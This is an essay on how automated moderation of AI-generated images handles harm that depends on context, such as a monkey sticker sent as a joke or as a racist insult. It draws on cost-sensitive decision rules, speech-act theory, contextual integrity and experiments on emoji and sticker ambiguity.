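# Judging generated images whose harm depends on the conversation

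## Context-dependent images and the systems that check them

Output moderation means checking what an AI system has produced, before or after it reaches anyone. For image generators, which turn typed descriptions into pictures, software has to do most of this checking because there are too many images for staff to review. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tools produce 4 billion images a week. Software has a fair chance of catching harm that lies in the picture itself, such as pornography or gore. Context-dependent harm, by contrast, is harm that a picture does in some conversations but not in others. Much of the evidence on how well automated checks can judge it comes from emoji, text comments and memes, with less from generated images.

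Someone might type "happy monkey" into a messaging app that generates stickers, the small pictures people send in a chat as messages or reactions, and get a grinning cartoon monkey with its arms in the air. A woman could send that sticker to the friend she went to the zoo with. A stranger could post the same sticker under a photograph of a Black footballer. A Black user who has had monkey pictures in his replies all week could post it with a line mocking the people who sent them. A fan could include it in a post condemning racism, to show what players are sent.

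The image file is identical in all four. Under the footballer's photograph it is a racist insult, while the mocking post and the condemning post use it against people who make that insult. A filter that blocks the sticker everywhere also silences people who object to the abuse, while one that allows it everywhere lets the abuse through. The example is invented, but the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, records the same range of uses for the monkey emoji. The Board's *Board to Analyze Racism Against Soccer Players Online During Major Sports Events* (2026) announces new cases, including Facebook posts that discussed or condemned monkey insults against Kylian Mbappé and Vinícius Júnior. Meta took those posts down and later restored them.

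### Harm in the picture and harm outside it

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, distinguish between denoted and contextual harms from generated pictures of real people. They take the distinction from the semiotician Roland Barthes, for whom a sign denotes its literal content and connotes something further. A nude picture of an identifiable person can harm that person regardless of who sees it or what the viewer knows. A generated picture of police officers arresting Donald Trump could damage democratic debate, but that harm does not arise when a viewer has never heard of Trump or his prosecution and sees only some officers and a man.

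The monkey sticker is also a contextual harm, but unlike the arrest picture, it can't be judged from public knowledge alone. The knowledge needed to understand the arrest picture is the same for every copy, and a model can get it by reading enough news. Fu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *PRJ*, give the example of a red armband, which is harmless in one setting and toxic in another because of its historical, political or cultural associations. Much of that background is public knowledge too. With the sticker, knowing that racists liken Black people to monkeys is only enough to make a checker suspicious. The remaining facts are specific to one conversation, and a model can't learn them by reading about the world.

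The remedies differ too. Bariach and colleagues suggest that a watermark could remove much of the harm from the arrest picture, since viewers would know that the event never took place. A watermark would not make the cartoon monkey less harmful, because viewers already know it isn't a photograph.

"Contextual" has a second meaning in this literature. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes contextual harms from algorithmic ones. Algorithmic harms come from the way the system works, often from its training data, as when a generator draws every "CEO" as a man. Contextual harms arise when people use a deployed system to do damage in a particular social setting, such as by abusing another user. If a harasser generates a nude picture of a classmate, Bariach and colleagues would call the harm denoted, because anyone can see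 it, while Hao and colleagues would call it contextual, because a person brought it about. The monkey under the footballer's photograph is contextual in both senses. From here on, "contextual" has the narrower meaning of harm that a viewer cannot establish from the picture alone.

That narrower meaning does not cover every harmful picture that looks tame. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "functional visual harm" for risk that comes from what a picture enables, beyond what it depicts. Its examples include a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medicines and fabricated records that support a false claim, neither of which needs to contain blood or nudity. Unlike the monkey picture, though, the poster itself often lets a careful reader work out what it would lead a child to do, so a check that has only the picture can at least attempt a judgement.

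The timing of the harm also matters. Bariach and colleagues separate harm done by generating a picture from harm done by distributing it. Sexual images of a real person can wrong that person as soon as they exist, and some countries punish even private possession of child abuse images. A misleading picture of a politician may do no harm until its maker shows it to someone. The sticker likewise insults no one until its maker posts it. For harms of this kind, Bariach and colleagues look mainly to the services that distribute pictures, because those services can examine the context. They expect makers of generators to have trouble predicting contextual harms that leave no visible trace.

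### Who sends it, to whom, and in reply to what

Three things make up the context that the picture leaves out: who sends it, to whom, and in reply to what.

The mocking post is the clearest case where the sender matters, because a Black user may post the monkey to discuss the abuse he receives from strangers who post it at him. But the sender's race is hard to establish, since an account may not state it or may misstate it. The Oversight Board, for example, could not verify the identity of users who appeared to be Black and used the monkey emoji about themselves.

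The same sticker from the same sender can mean different things to different recipients. If a man sends a monkey sticker to his younger brother, whom the family has called "monkey" since he learned to climb, it is affectionate. If he sends it to a Black colleague he barely knows, the colleague has good reason to take it as an insult, whatever the man intended. The difference depends partly on who the recipient is and partly on the relationship between the two people. A moderation system may have the recipient's account data but no information about the relationship, which can rest on years of conversation outside the app.

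The sticker's meaning also depends on the message before it. It is an answer if it follows "What was your favourite animal today?" but abuse if it follows a photograph of a Black player who has just missed a penalty. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* describes a real instance with emoji. An Instagram user condemned teenagers in a video for shouting a racist slur at a Black woman in Ireland, and a commenter under the video looked forward to "glorious fun" with all the monkeys out in the street. Readers need the video to identify the people the commenter had in mind, because the emoji alone don't show who they are.

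### Where a check can run

A check can run on the prompt, on the finished image, on the whole session with the generator, when someone sends the image, or after someone reports it. Different information is available at each point.

**The prompt.** Software can check the user's prompt before any image is generated. Hao and colleagues describe this input filter as a separate machine-learning system that blocks generation if, for instance, it finds a racial slur in the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two checks at this stage. A language model first compares the request with the company's policy. A second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, then checks all the text and images that enter the image tool, so it can stop malicious edits of uploaded photographs as well as malicious descriptions. Prompts can reveal a good deal about intent, but the prompt for the sticker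 was only "happy monkey", and a user who means to insult a footballer doesn't need to type the footballer's name.

**The finished image.** An output filter examines the picture before the user sees it and withholds it if it breaks the rules. The simplest kind, an image-only filter, receives the picture and nothing from the conversation around it. Some filters also receive the prompt. Zhu and colleagues, for example, ran Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 both on pictures alone and on pictures with their prompts, and ran four other dedicated detectors on pictures alone. The prompt may help with an ambiguous picture, but it is a message to the generator and not part of the chat in which the sticker ends up.

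Many newer filters are vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. A moderator can give such a model a picture and a written policy, ask whether the picture breaks the policy, and get a reason along with the verdict. Older image classifiers typically return only a yes or no. Fu and colleagues' system uses a vision-language model as the first of several steps. The model writes a caption and a list of features, the system looks these up in a store of knowledge about harmful content, and a language model then judges the result against a table of harms. The system can look up what an armband has stood for, so it is in one sense context-aware, as Fu and colleagues call it. But the caption comes from the picture, and every later step depends on the caption, which for the sticker would be something like "a cartoon monkey with raised arms" in all four chats.

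A vision-language model accepts text as well as images, so it can also read the messages surrounding an image. Whether it receives them depends on where it runs.

Current image generators let a user ask for a picture, then for a change, then for another picture with the same characters, and they keep the earlier steps in memory. A check can also use the whole session. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One reads the new prompt together with the earlier prompts and pictures, and can end the session before the next picture appears. The other waits for the complete series of pictures and judges them as a set. Both aim to catch meanings that a user spreads over several requests, each innocent when checked alone. Review can also happen after the session. OpenAI describes such a procedure for biological misuse, in which automated systems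 and human reviewers look for patterns over time and the company suspends some accounts.

A session check covers only what the user and the generator have exchanged. The friend from the zoo and the footballer are not part of that exchange, so the check misses the conversation that matters to the sticker. If a user wanted only one monkey, the session contains one prompt and one picture, and reading all of it adds nothing to reading the prompt.

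When someone posts or sends the picture, the job of checking it passes from the generator to the service that carries the message, which may belong to a different company. Only then are there a sender, a recipient and a preceding message. On a public page, the service has all of this, or at least what users have written there. Meta told the Oversight Board that its automated systems analyse the entire post and its key metadata, and that it also asks human reviewers to consider the main post and related comments.

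Some private chats are end-to-end encrypted, which means the sender's device scrambles each message so that only the devices of the people in the chat can unscramble it. Meta's *End-to-End Encryption* (2024) promises this by default for personal one-to-one chats on Messenger, and states that nobody else can see what people send, "not even Meta". A check on the company's servers therefore can't access the sticker or the message it answers. A check on the phone itself could in principle access both, because the phone has to show the chat to its owner.

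When a recipient reports a message, the company can receive content it could not otherwise read, but the amount of context depends on the app. WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone* says that a report includes the last five messages the reported person or group sent to the user, along with the account or group ID, the time of sending and the type of message. It does not list the reporter's own messages. If the monkey image was a reply to something the reporter wrote, a reviewer with only the listed material would not see the message it answered. Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger* says that reporting an encrypted conversation sends the company recent messages from that conversation.

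A report also shows that someone objected, which is useful evidence when so little can be judged from the picture alone. But it comes after the footballer has seen the monkey, and if nobody complains, this kind of check doesn't happen.

### How to count a filter's mistakes

Tests of filters usually measure recall, the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. A filter can raise its recall by flagging more of everything, so neither number means much without the other.

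Suppose people send the monkey sticker 1,000 times, 100 times as an insult and 900 times harmlessly. A filter that flags 80 of the insults and 90 of the harmless uses has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, but more than half of the 170 messages it flags are harmless. The share of wrong flags grows as the abuse becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 uses were insults, the same two rates would give 8 correct flags and 99 wrong ones.

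The example counts sendings, and for context-dependent harm that is the only count that makes sense. Evaluations of image generators often count pictures. Hao and colleagues define the safe rate of a generator, for a given set of prompts, as

safe rate = 1 − (number of harmful images ÷ number of images generated)

and illustrate it with sexually explicit, violent and hateful content. For explicit or gory pictures the sum is straightforward, because a rater can label each one as soon as it exists. The monkey sticker has no place in that sum yet, on either side, until somebody has sent it to someone.

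## What a filter that sees only the image cannot decide

Suppose a service could look back over every occasion on which people sent the monkey sticker, and found that a share p of those uses did harm. An image-only filter receives the same input each time, so it gives the same verdict each time. If it allows the sticker, it is wrong about the harmful uses, a share p of the total. If it blocks the sticker, it is wrong about the harmless ones, a share 1 − p. The better of the two policies gives

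lowest possible error rate = min(p, 1 − p)

If 30 per cent of the sticker's uses are harmful, a filter that sees only the image misjudges at least 30 per cent of all uses. Better image recognition doesn't help, because a filter can recognise the monkey perfectly and still make these mistakes. Blocking the sticker at random doesn't help either. If a share p of uses are harmful and the filter blocks a share q of the time, its error rate is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This always lies between p, the error rate of always allowing the sticker, and 1 − p, the error rate of always blocking it.

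This limit is a simple case of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given kind of data. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, write it as the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all inputs, where η is the probability that an input belongs to the class the classifier is meant to detect. For an image-only filter, η is the picture's p. Pictures that are harmful in almost every conversation, or in almost none, add very little to the average, and most of the unavoidable error comes from pictures in between.

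The lowest error rate a classifier can achieve depends on what it sees. Ushio and colleagues give an example from object recognition, using a collection of very small photographs called CIFAR-10. Its labels are in effect those of the full-sized originals. When other researchers asked people to label the shrunken versions, the people were less certain, and an error limit calculated from their answers was higher than the error rate a good model had already achieved against the original labels. Tests of stickers can go wrong in the same way. If raters see only the sticker, their disagreement gives the limit for an image-only filter, and a filter that also reads the chat may do better. Extra information can't raise the limit, because a classifier can ignore it, but it lowers the limit only if it changes some verdicts. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

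Generated pictures complicate the count because two requests for "happy monkey" rarely produce the same file. The argument still works if p is the share of harmful uses among all pictures that look alike to the filter. But people can also request a picture for a specific occasion, and its content may then reveal its purpose. If a harasser asks for a monkey in the footballer's club shirt, part of the context is in the picture, where a filter can detect it.

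### What the mistakes cost

An error rate counts a missed insult and a wrongly blocked greeting as equally bad. To weigh them differently, let B be the cost of blocking a harmless use and M the cost of missing a harmful one, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. Blocking the picture then has an expected cost of (1 − p)B per use, and allowing it has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)B < pM. Adding pB to both sides gives B < p(B + M), and so the rule is

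block if p > B/(B + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) restates it. The costs needn't be money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. When B and M are equal, the threshold is one half. When M is much larger than B, it can make sense to block something that is probably harmless, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

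In this invented example, people send the sticker 1,000 times, and 3 per cent of those uses are insults. The service counts a missed insult as 20 times as bad as a wrong block, so M = 20 and B = 1. An image-only filter should allow the sticker because 3 per cent is below the threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. The table compares that policy with three others, in which the context-aware check has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent.

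| Policy | Missed insults | Wrong blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every use | 30 | 0 | 600 |
| Block every use | 0 | 970 | 970 |
| Check every use in context | 3 | 19.4 | about 79 |
| Check half the uses in context, allow the rest | 16.5 | 9.7 | about 340 |

The context-aware check removes most of the cost, though only 58 per cent of what it blocks is harmful. Its error rate is 2.2 per cent, against 3 per cent for allowing everything, so a service that looked only at accuracy would see little reason to pay for it. Ling and Sheng note that when one class is rare and both kinds of mistake count the same, it is often right to predict the common class every time. In the last row, the service can read the context of only half the uses, and the other half accounts for 300 of the total cost of 340.

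Using context isn't always worthwhile. If only one use in 1,000 were an insult, the same check would produce a total loss of about 22, compared with 20 for allowing everything, because it would block about 20 harmless messages to catch at most one insult.

The answer also depends heavily on M, which nobody has a good way to measure. If M is 40, the threshold falls to 2.4 per cent and the filter should block the sticker everywhere. M also varies with the target. In *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, a public comment to the Oversight Board, Gerbrandt and Howard (2025) argue that Meta should have removed a post that may have been a veiled threat, because human rights defenders face a high risk of harm. In the terms used here, that risk raises M and so lowers the threshold. An image-only filter can't identify the target, so it has to use an average M as well as an average p.

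### Sending a picture as an act

The calculation assumes that some uses are harmful and others aren't. One account of the difference is speech-act theory, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* and concerns what people do by speaking. *Ambiguous Threats* (Fisher and Howard, 2024) applies his ideas to content moderation. In its example, a speaker can use the sentence "The window is open" to inform a listener, order a tenant to close the window, or warn the parent of a small child in a fourth-floor flat. Informing, ordering and warning are illocutionary acts, which a speaker performs in saying the words. The consequences, such as the parent taking more care, are perlocutionary effects.

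People can perform speech acts without words. In *Memes War*, a study of political pictures in Brazilian WhatsApp groups, Ghisoni da Silva (2020) points out that a raised hand at an auction is a bid, and treats sending or posting a picture as a speech act too. *Photographic Deception* (Bátori, 2015) traces the theory of picture acts to work by Kjørup and Novitz in the 1970s. Pictures may be especially sensitive to context because, according to *Acting with pictures*, they tend to leave so much undetermined that any change of context easily alters their effect. A filter that sees only the image cannot tell whether a picture of a monkey was sent as a joke or an insult.

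Fisher and Howard propose that a moderator first ask what the sender is doing, then leave clearly legitimate acts alone and remove clearly illegitimate ones. The moderator should weigh an act's likely harm against its likely benefit only if the act is ambiguous. Philosophers disagree about whether the kind of act depends on the speaker's intention, the audience's understanding or social convention. Fisher and Howard use the interpretation a reasonable audience would reach, which takes account of all three. By that standard, the monkey sent to a barely known Black colleague can be an insult even if the sender did not intend one.

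Fisher and Howard's approach conflicts with the cost rule. With M at 20, the rule blocks a picture that is innocent in 95 per cent of its uses. Fisher and Howard reject removing everything that might break a rule, because that burdens speakers too much. They also reject moderation by expected harm alone. They imagine a celebrity who posts a plain criticism of someone, and whose most zealous fans will try to seriously harm anyone she disagrees with. If the platform removed her post, her freedom to speak would depend on how her worst followers behave. Someone who accepts this argument can keep the cost rule for ambiguous cases, but every use of the monkey sticker is ambiguous when a filter sees only the image.

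Speech-act theory is an awkward fit for stickers in some ways, because many stickers are jokes and Austin set jokes aside, along with plays and poems. Friggieri (2014), in *Etiolations*, quotes Austin's remark that such utterances "would not be seriously meant". Fisher and Howard reply that if "death to" a political leader isn't serious, it isn't a threat. The reply works less well for insults, since a racist joke can still insult its target.

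The theory also usually starts with one speaker. Barnes (2023), in *Who Do You Speak For?*, treats online abuse as a collective speech act that subordinates its targets. If 500 strangers each post one monkey under the footballer's photograph, a moderator who sees a single post may take it for a feeble joke. The number of posts is part of the abuse, and the moderator could not see that number even from the full conversation between one sender and the footballer.

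### Contextual integrity

The second account comes from the theory of privacy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. On this view, patients who tell their doctors about an illness give up some secrecy but no privacy. What counts as appropriate depends on the setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, notes that in a medical setting a patient may properly discuss a physical condition but not a salary.

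A full description of an information flow includes the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, such as consent, confidence or legal duty). Nissenbaum cites survey experiments as evidence that people read a description differently when it leaves out some of these elements. A picture on its own shows at most the subject and the type of information.

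A real student may send her friends a generated cartoon of herself in a hospital bed to tell them she is ill. If a classmate who learned of her illness in confidence sends the same cartoon to the whole year group, the classmate violates her privacy. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests AI agents on such pairs, with each image in one appropriate and one inappropriate flow of information.

A moderator can use the five parameters as a checklist of facts to look for. They also suggest remedies short of a ban. Nissenbaum argues that regulators can restrict who receives information, or change the terms, without stopping the flow altogether. A messaging service could likewise let friends exchange monkey stickers but prevent users from posting them under strangers' photographs.

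Contextual integrity covers personal information, however, and the monkey sticker contains none. The footballer is complaining about an insult, not about a fact reaching the wrong people. A moderator could call him the subject and "racist insult" the type of information, but that would assume the sticker is a racist insult, which is what the moderator has to decide. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded by the computer scientist Anupam Datta's suggestion of adding a sixth parameter for use. It is meant for what organisations do with data they hold, and it wouldn't identify an insult either. Speech-act theory is the better guide to the monkey sticker, while contextual integrity is more useful when a generated picture reveals something about a real person.

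Contextual integrity also relies on social norms, which can be hard to find in a chat. Criado and Such (2015), in *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks*, observe that online contexts are implicit and keep changing. They designed a software assistant that learns the norms from the messages its user receives and warns the user before a message breaks them. In their example, Alice and Bob are workmates who swap dirty jokes, and the assistant takes their past exchanges into account even if such jokes would be inappropriate among their other colleagues. It treats frequently mentioned topics as appropriate and rarely mentioned ones as inappropriate. This may be reasonable for privacy, but it would be a bad way to detect abuse, because in a group whose members share monkey jokes about Black players every day, the assistant would learn that the jokes are acceptable.

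### When the context is missing, false or still to come

A moderator often doesn't have the facts that either theory calls for. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines 50 posts that carried a warning label on the social network Bluesky but that most human raters judged safe. Some were replies that the raters saw without the rest of the thread, so they couldn't assess the tone or intent. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) says that moderators have to decide very quickly and may not be able to get the context they need. The relevant fact can also be well outside the conversation. In a test case from *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a request for generic advice looks harmless until a moderator reads seven weeks of the user's comments and learns that the user is going through a bankruptcy.

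The table was based on the assumption that insults were equally common in the half the service could read and the half it couldn't, but people who send abuse have a reason to prefer the unreadable half. Suppose 25 of the 30 insults were there. Then p would be 5 per cent in that half, just over the threshold, and the cost rule would favour blocking the sticker for everyone in it, including 475 harmless uses.

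Context can also be false. A harasser can add a friendly caption, or use a second account to ask a question that makes the monkey look like an innocent answer. If such tricks cut the check's recall to 45 per cent, its error score in the invented example would rise from 79 to about 349, still below the 600 for allowing everything. Sometimes the false context itself causes the harm. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) gives the example of a generated protest scene that is harmless with an accurate description but harmful with a caption that places it at a different event.

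A service can also ask the sender what an unclear post means. Fisher and Howard suggest an automatic prompt that encourages people to clarify such posts, because they think speakers have a duty to be clear when the risk of harm is serious. A harasser can lie in reply, but the prompt lets an innocent sender add a few words and avoid a block.

A correct verdict may become wrong when someone forwards the picture. The younger brother with the family nickname could send his monkey sticker to a cousin, who posts it under the footballer's photograph. Criado and Such call the movement of information from one context to another "dissemination". Ghisoni da Silva describes how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, passed pictures from group to group on a large scale, including one of the former president Lula as a rat. Each forwarding has a new sender and new recipients, so on the speech-act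 view it is a new act. Forwarding can also make an abusive picture harmless, as when the footballer sends the sticker to his lawyer as evidence.

A service therefore has to judge an image each time it is sent, and some common tools make that difficult. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* lists perceptual hash matching among the usual methods of moderation. A perceptual hash is a short code calculated from a picture's appearance that lets software recognise near-identical copies. Hash matching works well for pictures that are harmful wherever they appear. But if a moderator reads a whole conversation, correctly removes the monkey picture and adds its hash to a blocklist, the service will judge every later copy by the image alone.

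An image generator may have to decide before anyone has chosen a recipient. A new picture also has no record of past uses, so the generator has to estimate p from similar pictures. A good check at the point of sending makes this decision easier. If it catches 90 per cent of insults, allowing the picture at generation leads to only a tenth of the harm. M then falls from 20 to 2 and the threshold rises from 4.8 to 33 per cent, ignoring any pictures the later check wrongly blocks. A company that runs both the generator and the messaging app could then allow most ambiguous pictures at generation, but a generator whose users take their pictures elsewhere can't count on a second check.

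### The case for judging only the image

Image-only rules work best on pictures that are harmful in nearly every use, because context would change few verdicts. Their defenders can also argue for using them on ambiguous pictures, on grounds of predictability, equal treatment and privacy.

Fisher and Howard emphasise that people have an interest in knowing how a platform will treat what they post. If a service bans a picture outright, everyone can learn the rule. But a context-aware verdict may depend on how a machine interprets a friendship, and human moderators struggle with that too. The interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* says it is sometimes hard to distinguish friendly banter from real harm.

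But an image-only filter that follows the cost rule isn't very predictable either. If insults rose from 3 to 6 per cent of the sticker's uses during a football tournament, the filter would have to start blocking a sticker it had allowed the week before, and people who had used it harmlessly for years would not know why. Most people can understand a rule against using pictures to demean others, and they usually have more information about their own conversations than the filter has.

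The argument from equal treatment is harder to answer. An image-only filter gives everyone the same verdict on the same picture and never has to guess anyone's race. A service that allowed the monkey only from Black users would have to guess, and would sometimes be wrong. But the same verdict doesn't affect everyone equally. Blocking the image burdens people who object to the abuse most, while allowing it burdens the targets most. Some useful context also doesn't require guessing anyone's identity, such as the message the sticker answers and whether the two people have ever written to each other.

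*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) offers some evidence against universal rules. Its moderation system performed better when it had information about individual users, and the gains extended across demographic groups. But the system predicts what a particular user will find harmful, and the footballer's objection to the monkey doesn't depend on his being unusually sensitive.

Privacy is the best reason to look only at the image. A context-aware check has to read people's conversations, and contextual integrity itself explains why they might object, because a message meant for a friend also reaches another recipient on terms neither friend chose. A service can limit the intrusion by reading only the preceding message, but this loses some of the context. It can run the check on the phone, which could also work in encrypted chats but still puts software between two friends. Or it can wait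 for the recipient to report the sticker, which happens only after the harm.

The calculation should also include the harm of reading people's conversations. In the invented example, checking every use in context reduces harm by about 520 units over 1,000 uses, or 0.52 per use, where one unit is the harm of one wrong block. If reading one conversation does more than about half as much harm as one wrong block, the service should allow the sticker without reading the conversations, even though all 30 insults will get through.

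## Experiments on how people read emoji, stickers and generated pictures

Some of the evidence on how often context changes a verdict comes from studies in which researchers showed people emoji, stickers and generated pictures, sometimes with words around them, and recorded how people interpreted them. Most of these studies measured how far people agree on a picture's meaning or mood, and few examined offence or harm.

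### Emoji with nothing around them

Częstochowska, Gligorić and colleagues (2022), in *On the Context-Free Ambiguity of Emoji*, collected descriptions of 1,289 emoji, nearly the whole standard set apart from flags and near-duplicates such as skin-tone versions. Each emoji received one-word descriptions from 30 participants, who saw it without any accompanying text. All 445 participants lived in the United States, and 97 per cent were native English speakers.

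Counting different answers would exaggerate the disagreement, because one person may call the fire emoji "fire" and another "hot". Częstochowska and colleagues therefore used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures the similarity: 1 for identical words and around 0 for unrelated ones. The score for each emoji is

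semantic variation = Σ f(v) × (1 − cos(e(v), e(v*)))

where the sum runs over all the words v that people used, f(v) is the share of people who chose v, e(v) is the embedding of v, and v* is the most common answer.

In an invented example, 18 of 30 people call an emoji "monkey", 9 call it "ape" and 3 call it "cheeky". "Ape" has a similarity of 0.7 to "monkey", and "cheeky" has 0.2. The 18 add nothing to the semantic variation, the 9 add 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the 3 add 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the total is 0.17.

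For comparison, the researchers drew 30 words at random from everyone's answers, calculated the same score, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average was 0.69, and 95 per cent of the scores lay between 0.57 and 0.88. Fifty-five emoji (4.3 per cent) fell inside that range, so people's answers for them varied about as much as words drawn at random. Sixteen emoji (1.2 per cent) scored zero because all 30 people gave the same word. The rest fell in between.

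The most ambiguous groups were symbols whose meanings have to be learned. Zodiac signs were the only category as ambiguous as random words on average, and symbols and objects from Japanese culture came third. A high ambiguity score can therefore mean either that an emoji has many meanings or that Americans don't know its meaning. Faces were in the middle of the ranking. People agreed most about food and drink, clothes, hearts and nature (which includes animals).

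That last result makes the study less useful to a moderator. The semantic-variation score measures only how much people agree on what a picture denotes. People probably agree very well on what a monkey emoji depicts, but the insult lies in what it connotes.

### One emoji, several drawings

Every phone maker draws its own version of each emoji, so the sender and the recipient may see different pictures. Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016), in *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"*, tested 22 popular emoji of faces and people as drawn by Apple, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and LG. They chose these partly because they expected them to be misunderstood more than emoji of objects. The 304 participants, all in the United States, rated the mood of each drawing from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive).

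The measure of disagreement was the average gap between two people's ratings. If three people rate a drawing 4, 3 and −2, the gaps are 1, 6 and 5, and the average is 4.

When two people rated the same drawing, their ratings differed by an average of 1.86 points, and they disagreed on whether it was positive, neutral or negative 25 per cent of the time. The average difference rose only to 2.03 points when they rated different companies' drawings of the same emoji. A few emoji had much larger differences. Participants described Google's "grinning face with smiling eyes" as "blissfully happy" and Apple's as "ready to fight", and the average difference between Apple's version and each of the others was more than 4.7 points.

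The sender and recipient of a generated sticker normally see the same file, so their phones don't show them different pictures. Most of the disagreement would probably remain, since people already disagreed about what a drawing meant when they saw the same one. Two requests for "happy monkey" can also produce pictures as different as a grin and a row of bared teeth, and nobody has tested either picture on readers.

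### Adding the rest of the message

Miller and colleagues had expected some of this disagreement to disappear once people saw the surrounding text. *Understanding Emoji Ambiguity in Context* (Miller, Kluver and colleagues, 2017) tested this with the ten emoji whose mood people had disagreed about most in the earlier study, including the monkey covering its eyes, and 20 tweets containing each. A group of 235 people rated the emoji alone, and another 2,247 rated them inside the tweets.

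The text made little difference. When people saw the same drawing, the average gap fell from 2.24 to 1.76 with text for the emoji of a person raising both hands, and rose from 1.63 to 1.94 for the relieved face. The other eight changes were not statistically significant. The monkey emoji's average gap was 1.88 without text and 2.06 with it.

Participants differed by a little over 0.7 points even about a plain heart, so Miller and colleagues treated any change below 0.7 as noise. None of the ten emoji showed a change that large. This standard is harsh because text can only be expected to remove disagreement above the level found for the heart, and for the raised hands it removed nearly a third of that excess. But a gentler standard still wouldn't support the original idea that text reduces disagreement, because the gap grew for six of the ten emoji.

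At least one later paper, *The New Modality* (Cappallo, Svetlichnaya and colleagues, 2018), cites the experiment as having found the opposite, that text makes the meaning of emoji substantially more distinct. The closest result in the original is a single case in which text reduced the disagreement between phones about Apple's old drawing of the grinning face. Miller and colleagues suggest that text may help when a picture has two clear and very different readings. If they are right, text may also help with the monkey sticker, which people can send as an affectionate joke or as a racist insult, but the evidence for this comes from only one drawing.

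The experiment also provides less evidence about conversational context than its title might suggest. The only context participants saw was the text of the same tweet. To make the tweets readable for strangers, the researchers excluded any that mentioned another user, contained a hashtag, link or picture, or came from a celebrity's account. These filters removed most clues about who was speaking to whom and what they were replying to.

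A second limit is that the measure compares people only with each other. Suppose everyone rates the monkey 3 on its own and −3 when it follows a cruel message. The gap between any two people is zero both times, even though the message reversed every rating. This kind of reversal, from harmless to harmful or back when a rater sees the context, is a label flip. Moderators need to know how common label flips are, but the average gap between people doesn't measure this.

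### Stickers in Chinese chats

Such changes appear when the same people judge a sticker and its text separately and then together. In *Impact of Stickers on Multimodal Chat Sentiment Analysis and Intent Recognition*, Shi, Ma and Kong (2024) built MSAIRS, a dataset of 3,118 items from messages and comments on Chinese platforms such as WeChat and QQ. Each item pairs a text with a sticker from the same sender. Five linguists labelled the mood of the text, of the sticker, and of the two together.

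| Mood | Text alone | Sticker alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 728 | 1,115 | 1,083 |
| Negative | 921 | 1,166 | 1,358 |
| Neutral | 1,469 | 837 | 677 |

These totals show the minimum number of labels that differ. The pair has 792 fewer neutral labels than the text alone, so adding the sticker must have changed the labels of at least 792 items, or 25 per cent. The comparison between the sticker alone and the pair matters more for an image-only filter. Negative labels rise from 1,166 for the sticker alone to 1,358 for the pair, so adding the text changed at least 192 labels, or 6 per cent. The true shares are probably higher, because changes that cancel out, such as one item going from positive to negative and another from negative to positive, do not show in the totals.

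Some of the changes depend on small details. Shi and colleagues show the sentence "School is about to start in a few days" with three stickers. Two of them look alike, but the writing on one turns a cheerful message into an angry one. *Read Between the Stickers* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests a newer model on the same dataset, describes a sticker of the cartoon mouse Jerry in which the caption is overjoyed but Jerry's body looks irritated. When sent with "I do really thank you!", the sticker turns the thanks into a complaint.

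However, mood alone doesn't identify an insult, because a sad message may attack no one and a taunt can look cheerful. MSAIRS helps distinguish them by labelling each item with one of 20 intents, such as thanking, joking or taunting, which resemble the illocutionary acts of speech-act theory. The linguists labelled the intent only for the text and sticker together, because Shi and colleagues considered it too hard to determine from either alone.

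Their tests of software support that decision. The best model given only the sticker identified the intent 21 per cent of the time. The best model given only the text reached 66 per cent, and Shi and colleagues' own model, which used both, reached 70 per cent. For mood, the figures were 58, 67 and 70 per cent. A sticker on its own evidently gives some idea of the mood but very little of why somebody sent it.

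The dataset probably makes stickers look easier to read than they are. Shi and colleagues collected messages with a clear intent, then discarded those on which the linguists couldn't agree. They also had GPT-4 label the items and dropped those where its intent label led to an unresolved dispute. The linguists also didn't know the people in the chats, and the labels don't show whether anyone took offence.

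Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Real-World Stickers Use*, kept more of the variety. Three annotators tagged each sticker without seeing a conversation, and a tag counted if at least two of them chose it. About 53 per cent of the stickers received two or more tags. One cartoon figure with its hands over its eyes could mean "Unbearable to look at" or "I saw nothing". But two tags can both be true of one use, so this doesn't show that half of all stickers are ambiguous.

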